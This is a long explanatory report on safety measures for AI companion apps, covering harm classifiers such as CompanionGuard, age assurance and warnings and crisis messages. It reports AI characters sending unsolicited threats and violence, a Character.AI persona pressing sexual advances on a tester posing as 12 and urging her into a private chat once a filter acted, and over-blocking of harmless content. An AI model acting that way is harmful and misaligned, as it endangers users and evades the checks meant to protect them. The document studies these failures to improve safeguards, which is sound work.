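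The standard check followed by the second one has the highest F1, but the best row also depends on the content and the app's users. Using the strict check first would stop another 760 harmful replies, but it would also block another 9,900 harmless ones, about 13 for each extra harmful reply stopped. That might be reasonable for graphic violence on an app for teenagers, but not for mild insults on an app for adults.

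A provider needs to know its error rates to make this choice sensibly. eSafety asked all four companies for theirs. Chub AI had none, and Nomi used to have figures for some tools but no longer recorded them. Chai rated its tools' error rates only as high, medium or low. Character.AI said it measures precision and recall, but eSafety's findings include no figures.

Research on real chats suggests that false alarms can be far more common than in the example. Ren and colleagues had 20 language models judge their 2,123 Replika conversations. Their annotator considered 465 of these harmless, and each model wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of those. GPT-4o did best overall, choosing the right category about 86% of the time, but it still flagged a quarter of the harmless conversations. The model with the fewest false alarms, a small version of Qwen3, chose the right category only 53% of the time.

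These false-alarm rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary chats. The dataset includes only conversations that at least four of the six screening models had flagged, so the harmless ones are hard cases. The individual rates also need some caution, because under that selection rule the six models should have wrongly flagged at least 67% of the harmless conversations on average, but their published rates average 45%.

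Ren and colleagues conclude that models flag conversations as harmful too readily, based partly on 16 of the 20 having precision below 80% for the "no harm" label. But precision that low means more than a fifth of the conversations those models labeled harmless were harmful, which is the opposite error. The false-alarm rates are better evidence for their conclusion.

### A guard model made for companions

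General guard models mostly screen for broad categories such as hate speech, sexual content and instructions for crimes. *CompanionSafe* introduces CompanionGuard, which also detects relational harm. It was trained on the conversations that went wrong in the paper's own test, CompanionEval.

Suppose a seven-turn chat becomes harmful at the companion's fourth reply. To train the CompanionGuard classifier, the researchers turn this chat into two examples. They label the chat up to the third reply safe, and the chat up to the fourth reply unsafe, naming the kind of harm. They discard the later turns. Because the two examples differ by only one exchange, CompanionGuard can learn which reply made the chat harmful. When the researchers trained it on whole conversations instead, it wrongly flagged 45.9% of the safe test examples, compared with 27.05% using this method.

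CompanionGuard was cheap to build because it adapts Llama Guard 3, a free model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and training took about half an hour on eight powerful chips. The training labels came from Claude Sonnet 5 rather than people, so CompanionGuard may have learned some of Claude's mistakes.

The researchers tested it on 857 examples kept out of training. The binary F1 in the table measures only how well a system distinguishes unsafe replies from safe ones. Macro-F1 also measures how well the system identifies the right category. It averages separate F1 scores for the 13 kinds of harm and for safe replies, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

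| System | Binary F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CompanionGuard | 77.46 | 68.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78.33 | 57.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.61 | 55.87 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.46 | 51.43 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 58.51 | 37.36 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26.41 | 20.20 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.66 | 5.24 |

CompanionGuard is clearly the best at identifying the kind of harm, which matters if a provider wants to treat an insult differently from encouragement to self-harm. Two general models did slightly better at the simpler task of detecting whether a reply is unsafe.

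All the systems in the table received the same 13-category policy, but not all of them could use it. The policy raised the binary F1 of gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that OpenAI designed to follow written policies, from 48.16 to 58.51. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard did worse with it than with their own policies.

Relational harm remains difficult to detect. CompanionGuard scored 78.12 on control and 76.40 on infidelity, but only 46.15 on manipulation and 24 on disregard, where the companion is dismissive or inattentive. Even so, 24 was the highest disregard score of any system, and the other three guard models scored zero. A classifier can detect control from an order, or infidelity from a declaration of love for somebody else, but to detect disregard it has to infer what the user needed and recognise that the reply doesn't provide it.

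*HRGuard* (2026), which deals with AI that helps people manipulate each other, suggests running a guard for relational harm alongside a general one. CompanionGuard's results support doing the same for AI companions, since the general guards performed worst on relational harms.

CompanionGuard's headline scores are less impressive than they look, because the test set contains 528 unsafe examples and only 329 safe ones. A program that flagged everything would achieve a binary F1 of 76.2, almost the same as CompanionGuard's. CompanionGuard is more useful because it passes most safe replies. Its published results imply a recall of about 74% and a precision of 81%.

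That precision would be much lower on live traffic. If 1% of replies were harmful and CompanionGuard kept the same error rates, only about one flag in 37 would be correct. The real result should be somewhat better, because the safe examples in the test come from conversations where a simulated user was pushing the companion towards harm, and ordinary chats are easier to classify.

CompanionGuard did worse on real chats, with a binary F1 of 59.32 on the Replika conversations that Ren and colleagues collected and 41.96 on another set of 1,391 real companion conversations. Since 78% of the Replika conversations are harmful, a score of 59.32 means that it missed more than half of the harmful ones, unless its flags were less accurate than random guesses. It still beat Llama Guard 3 with the same policy on both sets, so the training did carry over to real conversations, but a provider that relied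 on CompanionGuard alone would miss a lot of harmful content.

### A villain's line or a threat

In a smuggling story, the captain might say "I know which house is yours, and I'll be there by midnight" to a merchant who has cheated him. He might also say it to the user, who mentioned their street an hour earlier. A classifier that reads only this sentence can't tell the two cases apart.

Reading more of the conversation helps because it usually shows whom the captain is talking to and whether the user wanted a frightening story. But a crucial fact may appear only in the character card, which may describe the captain as a smuggler, or in stored memory, which may contain the user's real address. CompanionGuard reads its list of rules and the dialogue, has no separate input for a card or memories, and was trained on chats of at most seven turns. A provider can supply more context, but this makes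 the check slower and more expensive. A cascade can limit both the delay and the expense by using the full context only for replies that a quicker check has flagged.

A classifier also needs a rule that allows for fiction. In the policy used by *CompanionSafe*, physical aggression includes simulated harm to the user, other people or the companion itself, with no exception for stories. A classifier that followed this policy exactly would flag every duel. The misinformation category does exempt ordinary speech within a role-play, so a captain in a story may claim to have met a mermaid.

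In one conversation studied by Ren and colleagues, the user plays someone whose screams fall silent as a man drags them away, and Replika describes the attackers turning on one another while it slips past them towards the exit. The annotator labelled the scene harmless because both sides were role-playing. Some of the models labelled it physical aggression, which the researchers counted as a false alarm. But the researchers' instructions defined physical aggression to include simulated violence, so the models had applied the definition more literally than the annotator had. The provider has to settle this kind of disagreement by deciding what to forbid, because better classifiers won't resolve it.

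Chai and eSafety disagree about how to detect when a story is becoming harmful. eSafety asked the four companies whether they used sentiment analysis to notice when a user was in trouble, and none did. Chai considers sentiment analysis unsuitable for fiction and uses intent classification instead. When the classifier detects an intention to self-harm or to generate child sexual abuse material, a separate refusing model takes over. Chai says this model responds to self-harm by trying to calm the situation and offering resources, and to requests for abuse material by refusing and condemning them. However, eSafety lists Chai among the companies that did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm, so it is unclear how well this worked in practice.

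eSafety accepts that some forms of sentiment analysis struggle with intent and coded language. It argues that a suitably trained language model can interpret both, and can detect when a conversation starts to move towards a theme such as self-harm. At that point eSafety is recommending something very close to what Chai calls intent classification, so part of the dispute is about names.

Chai is right that users can write gloomy text without feeling gloomy. A user may enjoy describing a shipwreck with no survivors, so an alert after every sad scene would be useless. But eSafety has identified a gap, since a provider should notice when a user stops role-playing and writes "please stop, this is upsetting me". The provider could detect that message without scoring the mood of the whole story. Neither Chai nor eSafety gives error rates for its preferred method, so the evidence doesn't show which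 works better.

Neither method would be enough to catch unsolicited content, because both look for signs of trouble in what the user writes. A system also has to check whether the captain's reply follows from anything the user wanted.

### What too much blocking costs

For a user who receives 100 replies a day, the standard check in the example would wrongly block about five and the strict check about fifteen. Without either check, the same user would receive about one harmful reply a day. A wrongly blocked reply is a small annoyance in casual chat, but in a long story it may be the scene the user has spent an hour building up to.

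Deng et al. and Eom et al. both found that safety measures can also upset people. A provider that blocks too often may push users towards an app with no filter, though there is no good evidence on how many would leave.

Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) warn in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* that automated moderation can penalise content about marginalised groups more than other content, because the filters learn demeaning associations from their training data. The paper is about image generators, but text classifiers also learn from data and could have the same problem. For example, a filter might flag a kiss between two men but pass the same kiss between a man and a woman.

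Providers can test for this by changing one detail and comparing the results. Hao and colleagues propose such a test for image generators, in which requests for a "male CEO" and a "female CEO" should be about equally likely to produce sexual images. A companion provider could run several thousand love scenes and arguments through its filter, then swap the characters' sex, religion or nationality and see whether the number of flags changes. An overall false-alarm rate would not reveal the problem, because a small group can have a very high rate without changing the average much.

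### Changing the model instead

Hao and colleagues distinguish filters from two other ways to control what a character says, cleaning the training data and changing the model itself. They focused on filters because retraining a model or collecting new data takes time, whereas a provider can change a filter quickly when a new problem suddenly appears.

A filter has less to catch if the model rarely writes anything harmful. In CompanionEval's seven-turn test, a filter would have to stop about 91% of Qwen3-32B's unsafe chats to bring its unsafe rate down to GPT-5.6 Luna's, and CompanionGuard caught only about 74% of unsafe replies in its own test. Choosing a safer model can therefore achieve more than adding a filter to a less safe one. But CompanionEval did not measure how often the safer models refused stories that users wanted. A model can also be too restrictive, which is harder to notice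 than a filter's mistakes because the model just moves the story toward something duller.

A provider can also train its own model to be safer. Chai told eSafety that it used a "Family Friendly Score" to penalise toxic output during fine-tuning. Elsewhere in its answers, Chai described the score as a measure of pornographic output. Because a score influences only the behaviour it measures, this one would do little to discourage a quiet threat. To reduce unsolicited violence, the training would have to penalise violent replies to ordinary messages but not violence in stories where the user wanted it. Pairs of examples like those used for CompanionGuard could help with this.

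Users can set some limits themselves. Nomi lets people describe a companion's backstory, preferences and boundaries. If someone writes "never joke about drowning" and the app sends this to the model with every request, the limit still applies after older messages drop out of the model's context. It can also cover fears that no general classifier would screen for, without restricting other users. Nomi later added its own hidden instruction to every companion's boundaries to reject child sexual abuse material and encouragement of self-harm.

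Models don't always follow instructions, including a user's written boundaries. A provider could make these boundaries more reliable by also giving them to a guard model that follows written policies and having it check each reply. Even so, users can't list every scene that might upset them, and a teenager may prefer to set no boundaries.

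## Can a provider tell how old a user is?

A stricter filter for teenagers protects only those the provider correctly identifies as teenagers. Suppose the filter blocks 90% of graphic scenes, the adult version blocks none, and the provider mistakes 12% of minors for adults. The filter then blocks about 79% of the graphic scenes that minors would otherwise see. If half of the minors had lied about their age and nobody checked, it would block only 45%. A provider that can't tell the groups apart has to give 14-year-olds the adult version or adults the teenage one, so age checks also matter to adults who want dark stories.

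Age assurance means any method of finding out a user's age or age range. The methods that require the least effort from the user are generally the easiest to fool.

### Taking the user's word

With self-declaration, users enter a date of birth or tick a box at sign-up to show they meet the app's minimum age, so a 13-year-old can pass by giving a false answer.

A provider can give its app an age rating, such as adults only, and the app store can refuse to download the app to a device that appears to belong to a child. In mid-2025 Apple's version of this check worked only if a parent had switched on parental controls. A store rating also can't stop a child from opening a companion's website in a browser.

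eSafety found that Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi relied on self-declaration, store ratings or both between July and September 2025, and that none of them had robust age assurance. In its survey, 2% of Australians aged 10 to 17 had used a companion app meant for adults, which would be about 50,000 children nationally. Finding an underage user didn't always lead to action, either. Three of the companies said they permanently banned or suspended such users, while Chai did nothing.

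The companies have since made changes. Character.AI introduced age assurance for Australian users in early 2026, and Nomi told eSafety about improvements it had made or was planning. In its account of age assurance, eSafety doesn't explain how either company's checks work or how often they fail. Chub AI withdrew from Australia. Chai had ended free access there by March 2026, so Australian users now need a paid subscription to chat. That will put off many children, but it is a weak age check because a child may be able to pay with a gift card or a parent's account.

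### Inferring age from behaviour

A provider can also estimate age from how someone uses the app, which requires nothing extra from the user. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long they have had the account. If the system predicts that the user may be under 18, it moves the account to the teenage version, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth. That version reduces graphic violence and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. The prediction can change, so an adult may lose these features after months of using them.

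OpenAI's stated rule is to treat a user as under 18 when its system isn't confident of their age, and to let adults prove otherwise (Fortune, 2025). The rule follows from the company's choice, set out in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), to put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict.

OpenAI says on its help page that its age predictions are imperfect, but it gives no error rates. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in March 2026 that the system had misclassified minors as adults in about 12% of cases. At that rate, about 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week would get the adult version. The error rate is probably higher for 17-year-olds than for 13-year-olds, whose interests and habits differ more from an adult's.

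The importance of errors in judging age depends on what the adult version allows. A 12% error rate may be tolerable if the adult version is only slightly less restricted, but not if it includes pornography. OpenAI planned an "Adult Mode" with erotic content, which its advisory board on wellbeing reportedly opposed unanimously. The company postponed the launch indefinitely.

Age-detection systems also mistake adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version, without saying how many. Even a low error rate could affect many people, because most users are adults. Suppose an app has 800 adults and 100 minors, and its system correctly identifies 88 of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It will restrict 40 adults, nearly a third of the 128 users it flags.

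Role-play probably makes it harder to infer a user's age on companion and character apps, because an adult may play a pupil at a school for wizards and a 15-year-old may play a widowed detective. A new account also has no history to infer age from, so a provider that starts everyone in the adult version will expose some children to adult content before it has enough evidence to move them.

### Estimating age from a face

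In facial age estimation, the user takes a live selfie, a program estimates their age from it, and the app compares the estimate with a cut-off. The program doesn't need to identify the user, and the provider can delete the photo afterwards.

The best public figures on the accuracy of age estimation from photographs come from NIST, the US standards institute. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested age-estimation algorithms on millions of official photographs. An August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms. On photos from immigration offices, Regula's algorithm was the most accurate for people aged 18 to 24, with an average error of 2.2 years.

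With errors of that size, a cut-off of 18 would let too many children through. Regula's algorithm needed a cut-off of 21 to keep the share of 16-year-olds who passed below 10%. Companies therefore often set the cut-off above 18. Under a policy called Challenge 25, anyone who appears to be 25 or over gets in, and everyone else has to prove their age in another way.

The table shows the share of people at each age who would pass with a cut-off of 25 or 28, using either Regula's algorithm or the latest Yoti algorithm in the test. Yoti is a British age-check company.

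| True age | Regula, cut-off 25 | Regula, cut-off 28 | Yoti, cut-off 25 | Yoti, cut-off 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| 17 | 2.4% | 0.5% | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| 18 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| 19 | 7.6% | 1.9% | 15.9% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 24.2% | 7.3% |

The choice of algorithm matters at least as much as the buffer. The worst algorithm tested passed 44% of 16-year-olds at a cut-off of 25 and 21% at a cut-off of 28.

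Suppose 1,000 16-year-olds and 10,000 adults whose ages are spread evenly from 18 to 71 try to join an adults-only companion app that uses Regula's algorithm.

| Cut-off | 16-year-olds who pass | Adults stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Fewer than 50 | 690 |
| 25 | 12 | 1,260 |
| 28 | 4 | 1,900 |

Raising the cut-off from 25 to 28 keeps out eight more 16-year-olds and stops 640 more adults, or 80 for each child. Those adults only have to show further proof of age, so the higher cut-off may be reasonable if the app contains extreme material. It would be harder to justify for an app with mild horror stories.

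Nearly all the adults stopped are young. People aged 18 to 24 make up 13% of the adults in this example, and a cut-off of 25 stops almost exactly that share. At that cut-off, the algorithm stops 96% of 18-year-olds and 88% of 20-year-olds. On an app whose users are mostly in their early twenties, the selfie check would clear few of them, so the provider would in practice be checking most users' documents.

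NIST also publishes a combined score for all under-18s, which looks much better than the figures for each age. Regula's score is 0.3% at a cut-off of 25. According to Hanaoka and colleagues, the score gives less weight to younger children because they are less likely to try to get in. But the published scores match the figures for each age only if the youngest children get the most weight. With the intended weights, Regula's score would be about 1.9%. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* gives a similar figure, 1.7%, as the lowest rate in May 2026, for a newer algorithm from Dermalog.

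Age estimates on companion apps are likely to be less accurate than these, because selfies are rarely as good as photos taken in an immigration office. NIST also tested webcam photos from border crossings, which had poorer lighting and more tilted heads. On those, the share of girls aged 14 to 17 estimated to be 25 or over rose from 5.6% to 19.7% with Yoti's algorithm, and from 1.2% to 3.9% with Regula's.

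Some groups of children also get less protection than others. At an age cut-off of 25, Regula's algorithm passed about 7% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa but 0.3% of the boys. Most of the other algorithms also passed more girls than boys. Biometric Update reports that the gaps between groups are shrinking in newer algorithms. A provider should still test its own system on each group, because a gap this large may not show up in an average.

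NIST didn't test make-up, disguises or repeated attempts. In a one-minute video of a researcher, his estimated age changed as he talked, smiled and frowned, and tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses. If each attempt were independent, a 16-year-old with a 1.2% chance of passing each time would have an 11% chance over ten attempts. The real figure is probably lower, since someone who looks young will look young in most photos, but a provider should still limit the number of attempts. It also needs to check that the camera is pointing at a live person, not a picture, though this wouldn't stop an older brother from taking the selfie for the user.

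### Checking a document or a card

A document check gives an actual date of birth. ChatGPT users who want to prove they are adults go through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. If the user uploads a document, Persona reads the date of birth and compares the photo with the selfie. The comparison makes it harder to use someone else's passport, though a good forgery or a similar-looking relative's passport may still get through.

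The main weakness of document checks is that some adults have no valid document or won't upload one. If this were true of 10% of the adults stopped in the example, a cut-off of 25 would shut out 126 of the 10,000, and a cut-off of 28 would shut out 190. These people would have to use the teenage version of ChatGPT, and they could lose their companion altogether if it were on an adults-only app.

Payment checks rely on some cards being issued only to adults. The user enters the card details, and the provider confirms with the card company that the card is valid. This requires no photo, but it excludes adults without such a card. It also shows only that the user has access to a card, which might belong to a parent.

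Providers can combine these methods so that few users have to go through the most intrusive one. An app could give everyone a milder version at first and ask for proof of age, such as a passport, only when someone wants graphic violence or sexual content.

### What users think

The long-term users Eom and colleagues interviewed supported age restrictions in principle but disagreed about how to enforce them. One argued that adults can recognise when a chat is becoming inappropriate and choose to steer away or go along with it, while children don't understand what they are seeing. That may well be true of children, but it overestimates how much control adults have. The interviewee who deleted a Nomi companion had recognised the problem and still couldn't steer the chat away from it.

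A third interviewee also favoured age limits but objected to OpenAI's plan to use Persona, calling it "unnecessary and violative of privacy" to attach names and birth dates to accounts. A fourth, who worked with teenagers, doubted that the checks would work because teenagers always "find a way".

### Privacy and the limits of checking

The privacy objection is especially serious for companion apps. A leak that linked someone's legal name to a year of confessions to a companion could end their marriage or get them fired. Some people talk to a companion because they can do it anonymously, and they may stop if they have to upload a passport.

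A provider can reduce this risk by learning only the user's age band. The user proves their age to a separate company that can't see their chats. That company tells the app "18 or over" without sharing the document, then deletes the evidence. ChatGPT's system does part of this. Persona, which runs the check, deletes the selfie or document within seven days and doesn't pass it on, but OpenAI may receive the user's date of birth, which is more than it needs to know whether they are 18 or over. The checking company may also learn which app the person wants to use, unless the system is designed to hide this.

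A provider can infer age from behaviour without asking for documents, but it has to analyse people's conversations for an additional purpose. OpenAI says users can stop this by verifying their age with Persona, if verification is available to them, so users who object have to choose between two intrusions. An age check may add less risk than it seems to for subscribers, because the provider may already have their name from the payment, but it could be a big change for someone using a free app under a nickname.

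*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, rejects age checks for all users. It argues that legislators are copying a flawed approach from social media that inconveniences adults and cuts children off from useful tools. Ambrose would instead require phones and computers to offer a "child flag". A parent would switch it on once, and the device would then signal to apps and websites that the user is underage. Any service with age-restricted content would have to check for the signal and block that content. Adults would not have to do anything, and chatbot companies would not have to collect more personal information.

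This is a good proposal for families who would use it. It would also reach small companion apps that can't afford a checking company, if they obeyed the law. But eSafety found that Apple's earlier system worked only when a parent had turned on the controls, and this proposal has the same weakness. A child with a second-hand phone or inattentive parents would look like an adult, and such children may be the ones who most need protection. The flag would therefore work better alongside other checks than in place of them. A provider could treat every flagged user as a child and ask the rest for proof of age only if they wanted adult content.

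Teenagers may also respond to a check by moving to an app that doesn't have one, and several hundred companion apps are available. Some may use a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to be in another country. In mid-2025, Chub AI recommended this to Australians who searched for companions it had blocked there, in a message ending "Please use a VPN". A teenager who moves to an app with weaker filters could end up worse off than before.

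There is no good evidence on how many teenagers move to apps that don't check age, and the number probably depends on what happens to users who fail a check. A user who can keep the same companion in a milder version has less reason to leave than one who loses it. This favours giving minors a milder version over turning them away, at least where that version is safe enough for them.

Even a perfect age check would not help a distressed adult. All 20 people in Eom and colleagues' study were adults and would have passed such a check, including the one who had lasting nightmares from unsolicited content.

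## Do warnings, opt-ins and help messages protect people?

Distressed adults who pass every age check may still see messages from the app, such as a warning before a violent scene or a helpline number. Most of these messages give the user information or a choice without changing the story. They cost the provider little, but they work only if people respond as the provider expects.

### What each message assumes

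| Message | When it appears | What it assumes about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Content warning | Before a violent or sexual scene | They can predict how the scene will affect them, and will skip it if necessary |
| Adult-content switch | In the settings, before a chat | They know what they will want later |
| Filter notice | After the app blocks a message or reply | They will believe the app over the character |
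| Rebuke | After a forbidden request | They meant the request and will stop if someone objects |
| AI reminder | At the start of a chat or at intervals | They may have lost sight of the fact that the character is a program |
| Time notice | After long use | They will stop once they know how long they have been chatting |
| Crisis message | After signs of self-harm or another emergency | They are speaking for themselves, not for a character, and are willing to contact a stranger |
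| Parental alert | After signs that a teenager is in danger | They have a parent who will notice the alert and respond well |

A message can do harm if it is based on a wrong assumption about the user. For example, a rebuke can shame someone who didn't ask for the violent or distressing content, and an alert about a teenager can go to a parent the teenager is afraid of.

### Warnings before a scene

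The best evidence on content warnings comes from research on texts and films. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the results of all the empirical studies of such warnings. People who had seen a warning felt just as bad after the upsetting material as people who had not. The warning also reliably made them feel worse while they waited for the material.

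Warnings either made no difference to whether people engaged with the material or, in specific circumstances, made them more likely to do so. Medical Xpress (2023) mentions a possible "forbidden fruit" effect, in which the warning makes the material more tempting. The researchers recommend against using warnings as a mental health tool, according to Life in Mind's summary of the study, *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*.

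*Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* describes a 2017 experiment in which Kimble, Koide and Flack gave 123 students a positive, negative or neutral warning before a passage about physical and sexual assault. Whichever warning the students had seen, their distress was highest right after reading and lower two and fourteen days later. This is reassuring about lasting effects, but every student had received a warning, so the experiment can't show how unwarned readers would have felt two weeks later. It also describes six studies by Sanson and colleagues, which compared people with and without warnings before readings and film clips and found that both groups reacted similarly.

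Students seem to expect some of the effects found in experiments. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 60% agreed that a warning would make them feel worse beforehand. But 48% thought it would lead them to avoid the material, and 71% thought it would lead others to do so, which doesn't fit the experimental results well. A provider therefore can't find out whether its warnings work just by asking users.

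### Can an app warn about a scene that doesn't exist yet?

*Typology of content warnings and trigger warnings* adopts a definition of a warning as a statement at the start of a text or video. Someone writing such a warning for a film can watch the whole film first, but a role-play has no finished text to check because the user and the model are still writing it.

An app could base a warning on the character card. From that warning, users might learn that the sea captain likes stories about shipwrecks, but not that he will mention their street twenty messages later. The app can also warn about individual replies, because a classifier can check each one before the user sees it. With the error rates of the standard check in the earlier example, someone who receives 100 replies a day would see about six warnings a day, five of them before harmless replies, and would probably soon start ignoring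 them.

If an app recognises that a reply is violent and that the user didn't want it, it can have the model write another instead of showing a warning. A warning makes more sense when the app can't tell whether the user wants the scene. The app could then offer a choice between the scene as written and a milder version. We can't tell from the research on passages and films how well that would work, because warnings there usually offer only the original material or nothing.

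I expect the finding about distress to carry over to generated scenes, since I see no obvious reason a warning would be more soothing there. The finding about anticipation may matter less for horror fans, who enjoy dread. Avoidance is the hardest to predict. Someone who has spent an hour on a story may be less willing to skip a scene than someone watching a film clip in a laboratory, but the app user can also change the scene with a single sentence.

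Warnings may also miss what upsets a particular person. The *Typology* notes that triggers in post-traumatic stress disorder are highly individual and unpredictable, so a general label such as "violence" won't help someone whose trigger is the smell of diesel. The Association for Psychological Science's *Caution* reports that earlier work on warnings focused on people with trauma. Bridgland suggests that people with depression or eating disorders could react similarly, but this still needs testing.

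### Adult-content switches

An adult-content switch lets users decide before the chat whether they want violent or sexual material. Their choice gives the provider some evidence of what they want, which it would otherwise have to infer by running a classifier on the conversation. People who leave the switch off also don't have to refuse each scene separately.

One switch for a whole account is only a rough guide to what a user wants, though. A user may turn on graphic violence for a war story, then open another chat to talk about a bad day at work. A switch for each story would fit their wishes better, but the app would still need to check for content the user didn't ask for.

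ChatGPT's teenage version has a "Reduce sensitive content" setting that is on by default and that teenagers can't turn off. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, found that ChatGPT kept refusing explicit sexual role-play in its tests. OpenAI's rules for users under 18 also tell the model not to enable first-person violent role-play, even when it is not graphic, which taken literally would include a fantasy game in which the user fights a dragon.

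The setting also protects only accounts that ChatGPT treats as belonging to teenagers. The institute's testers registered some accounts as adults and used them for many days. None of these accounts switched to the teenage version, even after the testers told ChatGPT they were 13 and its replies acknowledged this.

### When the app blocks something

Character.AI's pop-up about filtered replies could blame users for something the character had started. A notice could instead say that the app removed a violent reply and that the user did nothing wrong. That wording would be too generous if the user had asked for the content, so when the app can't tell whether they did, the notice should say only that the app removed the reply.

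A politer notice would not protect a user if the scene continues after the filter acts. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a 2025 test of Character.AI by two child-safety groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative. A character playing a 21-year-old kept making sexual advances to a tester who had said she was 12. When the app filtered one of the character's messages, the character urged her to move to a private chat. A child who trusts the character may follow its advice instead of the notice. In a case this serious, the app should end the scene, because removing one message lets the character continue.

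Providers also handled forbidden requests differently. According to eSafety, Character.AI showed a pop-up admonishing users in its under-18 version who tried to generate new child sexual abuse material. When Chub AI detected abuse images in users' prompts, it told them that their behaviour was criminal and deleted their accounts. Nomi advised users to stop when it detected certain image requests, and saved the details for later safety testing. eSafety criticised Chai and Nomi for not warning people about the risk and possible criminality of seeking abuse material.

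Such a warning may deter someone who is curious or doesn't know the law, but it gives someone with a persistent sexual interest in children no way to get help. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced messages that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. That seems better than a rebuke alone, provided the app still blocks the request and reports it where the law requires.

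### Reminders about AI and time

Reminding users that a character is a program could help a child who is unsure, or an adult whose companion has claimed to be human. But many distressed users already know this, like the man in Nguyen and colleagues' study who told Replika to pretend to be human for once. A reminder might have made things worse for the user who was sad to be confiding in an AI.

Eom and colleagues make a similar objection to usage-time warnings, which rely on users rationally choosing to stop once informed. They argue that companion platforms are designed to override this self-control by adapting to people's emotions.

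Their interviews partly support this argument. One interviewee, who relied emotionally on ChatGPT, was fully aware of it and said, "I am not blind. I see that I am." Another regularly reminded himself that he was talking to a language model and made sure that he could "always put it down". Neither would have learned anything new from a notice. A notice might help people who lose track of time without being dependent, but the study's committed users probably include few of them.

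The companion's replies also matter. ChatGPT's teenage version has reminders that may encourage breaks and make clear that it is an AI tool, but the Youth AI Safety Institute found that it still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it like a person. A short notice is unlikely to outweigh hundreds of friendly replies, or a companion that tries to keep people talking when they want to stop. Providers that want people to take breaks should first make sure that their companions let people end a conversation.

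### Crisis messages

A crisis message usually gives the user a helpline number or a link to a support service. Between July and September 2025, Character.AI directed users to help when it detected self-harm or eating disorder material in their prompts. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to help when self-harm came up. Chub AI couldn't have done so reliably, since it didn't try to detect self-harm in prompts.

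Chai's safeguards have probably changed. eSafety lists real-time redirection of prompts about certain harms among the improvements Chai had made or planned since receiving the regulator's notice. This may explain why Chai's account of its refusing model does not match eSafety's finding. Nomi also reported improving its detection of self-harm material.

Even ChatGPT, whose maker has far more resources, often misses a crisis. When the Youth AI Safety Institute tested its teenage version after launch, the chatbot failed to refer users to help in more than one in four of the cases that called for it, across the mental health conditions covered.

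A helpline number also doesn't make the rest of a reply safe. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group, tested ChatGPT with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that crisis panels and warnings often appeared alongside information that could help a child hurt themselves. The researchers rightly counted such answers as harmful, but a provider that measured only how often the panel appeared would count them as successes.

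These tests show only whether a crisis message appears. To find out whether it helps, a provider could compare two versions of the message, since withholding help from a control group would be wrong. A few days later, it could ask consenting users whether they had contacted anyone and how the message had made them feel. Counting clicks alone would be misleading, because some people click out of curiosity and others remember the number and call later without clicking.

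### A notice on the screen or a change of voice

The form of a safety message can also hurt users. The interviewee who felt stigmatised by a badge and a change of tone was a ChatGPT user, who told Eom and colleagues that the tone mattered most and that it felt "like a punishment". The user said such systems push people into more restricted conversations, and called this "digital redlining", after the practice of denying services to certain neighbourhoods. Another interviewee said filters had interrupted a harmless conversation about female sexual health.

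A third interviewee preferred the static banners in Google's Gemini, which stay on the screen without changing how the chatbot talks. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the banners gave legal and medical caveats, while the ChatGPT user was describing a response to an emotional disclosure. Users who don't mind a banner may also not read it. The interviews show that an abrupt change of tone can hurt, but they don't show that a static notice would protect someone in danger equally well.

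The change may hurt even more on a companion app, where people come for a particular voice. Someone who tells the sea captain that they feel worthless, and gets a stiff, legalistic reply, may conclude that they have driven him away too. Chai's method carries this risk because it switches the conversation to a different model. An abrupt switch makes sense when someone asks for child abuse material, but someone who mentions self-harm may experience it as rejection.

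Breaking character can stop a story that is making things worse, and it lets the app ask whether the user or their character is speaking. If someone playing a shipwrecked sailor writes "I don't want to be rescued", the app could pause and ask, "Is that the sailor, or you?" The question would give a user in trouble a chance to say so, while interrupting other users for only a few seconds.

False alarms are another reason to start with a gentle response. Suppose one message in 10,000 is a real cry for help, and a classifier catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 1% of all other messages. Only about one flag in 106 would be correct. A small panel would bother wrongly flagged users much less than a companion that suddenly turned distant. The app could show the panel after any flag, pause the story to ask whether the user is safe if the signs are stronger, and drop the role if the danger is clear.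 Throughout, the companion should stay kind and must not write anything that encourages self-harm.

### Alerts to parents

ChatGPT can alert a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's. Its system looks for signs that the teenager may hurt themselves, and a small team of trained reviewers decides whether to contact the parent, according to Brinsa. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that parents can't read the conversations and that an alert contains only the information they need to support the teenager.

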